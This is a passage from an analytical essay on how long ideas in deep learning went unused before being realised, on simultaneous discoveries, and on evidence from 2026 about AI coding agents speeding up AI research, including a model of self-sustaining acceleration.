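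On the strict list, o1 arrives 113 months after AlexNet instead of 143. The first 68 months are spent waiting for GPT-3's compute to become affordable, and the other 45 are working time. On the loose list, o1 arrives no earlier, because its date depends on GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so it is uncertain that money or chips determined GPT-4's date.

The result depends on the budget. With a backer willing to pay the 2012 price of about $38 million, GPT-3 could have followed GPT-2 in October 2017. On the strict list, o1 would then have arrived in April 2020, 53 months early. The 15 months of work on GPT-3 may also be too long. A team that saw prices falling could have written its code and run its small experiments before June 2018.

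Data is never the last dependency to arrive in this calculation. Web text was public from October 2011, and people could have written maths problems like those in GSM8K in any year. If GPT needed BookCorpus, released in June 2015, GPT and GPT-2 would each come seven months later, but GPT-3's date would not change.

The last column of the table adds up the unused time in the individual gaps. This total can be too low or too high. For the transformer it is too low, at 14 months against the chain's 31, because it takes the real dates of the encoder-decoder and residual connections as given. Other people could have built an encoder-decoder during the months Bahdanau spent waiting for one. For GPT-3 the total is too high, at 14 months against 8, because saving time on an early step doesn't help if the next step has to wait for hardware anyway.

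RLHF follows the same pattern. If it had started from the earlier GPT, the work on tuning text could have finished in February 2017 and the summariser in February 2018. InstructGPT would still have needed GPT-3, so it would have appeared in January 2021, and ChatGPT in November of that year, 12 months early. If ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5, which finished training in January 2022, it would not have appeared any earlier than it did.

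### Simultaneous discovery

The recalculation assumes that someone always starts on an idea as soon as it is possible. If that were roughly true, independent groups should often reach the same result at about the same time.

Sociologists have collected cases of the same discovery being made independently by different people for a century. Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) cites a list of some 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922. Merton argues that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned to the problem. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Merton's own collection had 264 cases from 1600 to 1950 and Dean Simonton's had 1,434 from 1350 to 1990. *Classics in Historiography of Science*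 quotes Merton's stronger claim from 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that the ones made only once are what needs explaining.

A simple model connects coincidences with unused time. Suppose that once an idea is possible, researchers discover it independently at a steady rate of once every T months. The first discovery then comes T months after the ready date on average, and the second comes another T months after the first. The chance that the second follows within g months is

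1 − e^(−g/T)

If T is 24 months, a rival appears within two months only 8% of the time. If rivals often appeared that quickly, it would suggest that ideas seldom go unused for years.

Deep learning has had plenty of near-ties:

| Result | Close parallel | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cho's recurrent encoder-decoder, June 2014 | Google's LSTM translator | 3 months |
| Attention, September 2014 | Neural Turing Machine | 7 weeks |
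| Joint formula for model and data size, September 2019 | Kaplan's scaling laws | 4 months |
| RMSNorm, October 2019 | The same simplification in Google's T5 | About a week |
| Training on a model's own correct proofs, February 2022 | STaR | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Same day |

The parallels are not all exact. Kaplan's laws, for instance, led to a different recommendation from the one Rosenfeld's formula implies.

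RMSNorm shows a flaw in the steady-rate model. Layer normalisation came out in July 2016, but nobody published RMSNorm, a simpler version of it, for 39 months. Then two groups did so within about a week of each other. At a steady rate of one discovery every 39 months, the chance of two publications that close together is under 1%. A likelier explanation is that many more people began building large transformers and looking for ways to simplify them in 2019, three years after the idea became possible.

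o1 also prompted both DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 by showing, four months earlier, that reasoning models worked. Researchers read the same papers and often know each other, so a shared fashion can lead them to the same idea at about the same time, whether or not its prerequisites are new. Li and colleagues report that multiple discoveries are not independent of one another, and that their numbers follow a power law. Their evidence for recent decades comes partly from the disruption index, which measures how far a paper displaces the earlier work it cites. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that nobody can infer breakthroughs from citation patterns in this way. The objection that fashion can produce coincidences does not depend on the index, though, and RMSNorm illustrates it without citation data.

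Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". Since failed attempts usually leave no record, historians can't say how many researchers it takes to make success likely. He warned that if funders cut duplicate projects to save money, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. He also pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again. Backpropagation is an example.

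Some long gaps also had no near-tie. Nobody else published a translator built on attention alone around June 2017, and the algebra behind DPO went undone for 44 months although its starting formula was in print. Near-ties are therefore good evidence that little time went unused once a field had turned to a problem, but poor evidence about the years before that, when most of the unused time in this record occurred.

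### Cheap thinking in 2026

If a lack of thinking caused the unused time, AI that does some of the thinking should shorten it. AI companies have begun to test something like this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all the code themselves, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the spending of the company's median researcher on coding agents rises from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

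Cunningham and colleagues collect reports of large gains in their September 2026 paper. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, researchers there estimated that Claude made them roughly four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

These are figures for code and for people's impressions of their own work, and AI models may improve at a different pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

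1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With half of a project spent writing code, an eightfold gain there makes the project 1.8 times faster. Experiments are another part that agents don't shorten much. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not produce a released model.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains are large enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

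(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The estimated return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The third number, estimated at about 6.5, measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

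The available evidence gives a lower figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI on engineering tasks. If productivity has since risen fourfold, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Fourfold is also very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey range, the figure falls to about 4%.

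The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. One 2026 estimate is that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and put the 9% above it. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that the gain per point is rising.

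They also show how a real speed-up could fade. Suppose a model's efficiency A depends on two parts of the training process whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two parts start equal and AI improves only the second, even an unlimited improvement in A₂ at most doubles A. The gains within a single part may also run out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from the common observation that agents are so far taking only the low-hanging fruit.

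A steady pace of progress in 2026 would not settle whether an acceleration has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and finds that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a generally more productive research field, even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

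The 2026 evidence is even less informative about unused time. Most of the gaps in the combined table lasted two years or more, and OpenAI's researchers have used agents heavily only since about the middle of 2026. If agents picked up a neglected idea this year, the paper may not be out yet. The agents' best results are also in work where a program can check the answer, such as making a given training run faster. Ending the unused months before attention or the transformer required somebody to decide that an unproven design was worth weeks of GPU time.

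Cunningham and colleagues describe the closest evidence on that kind of decision, an Anthropic comparison of what Claude and human researchers chose to do next in real research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. The comparison covered only choices within research that people had already decided to do.
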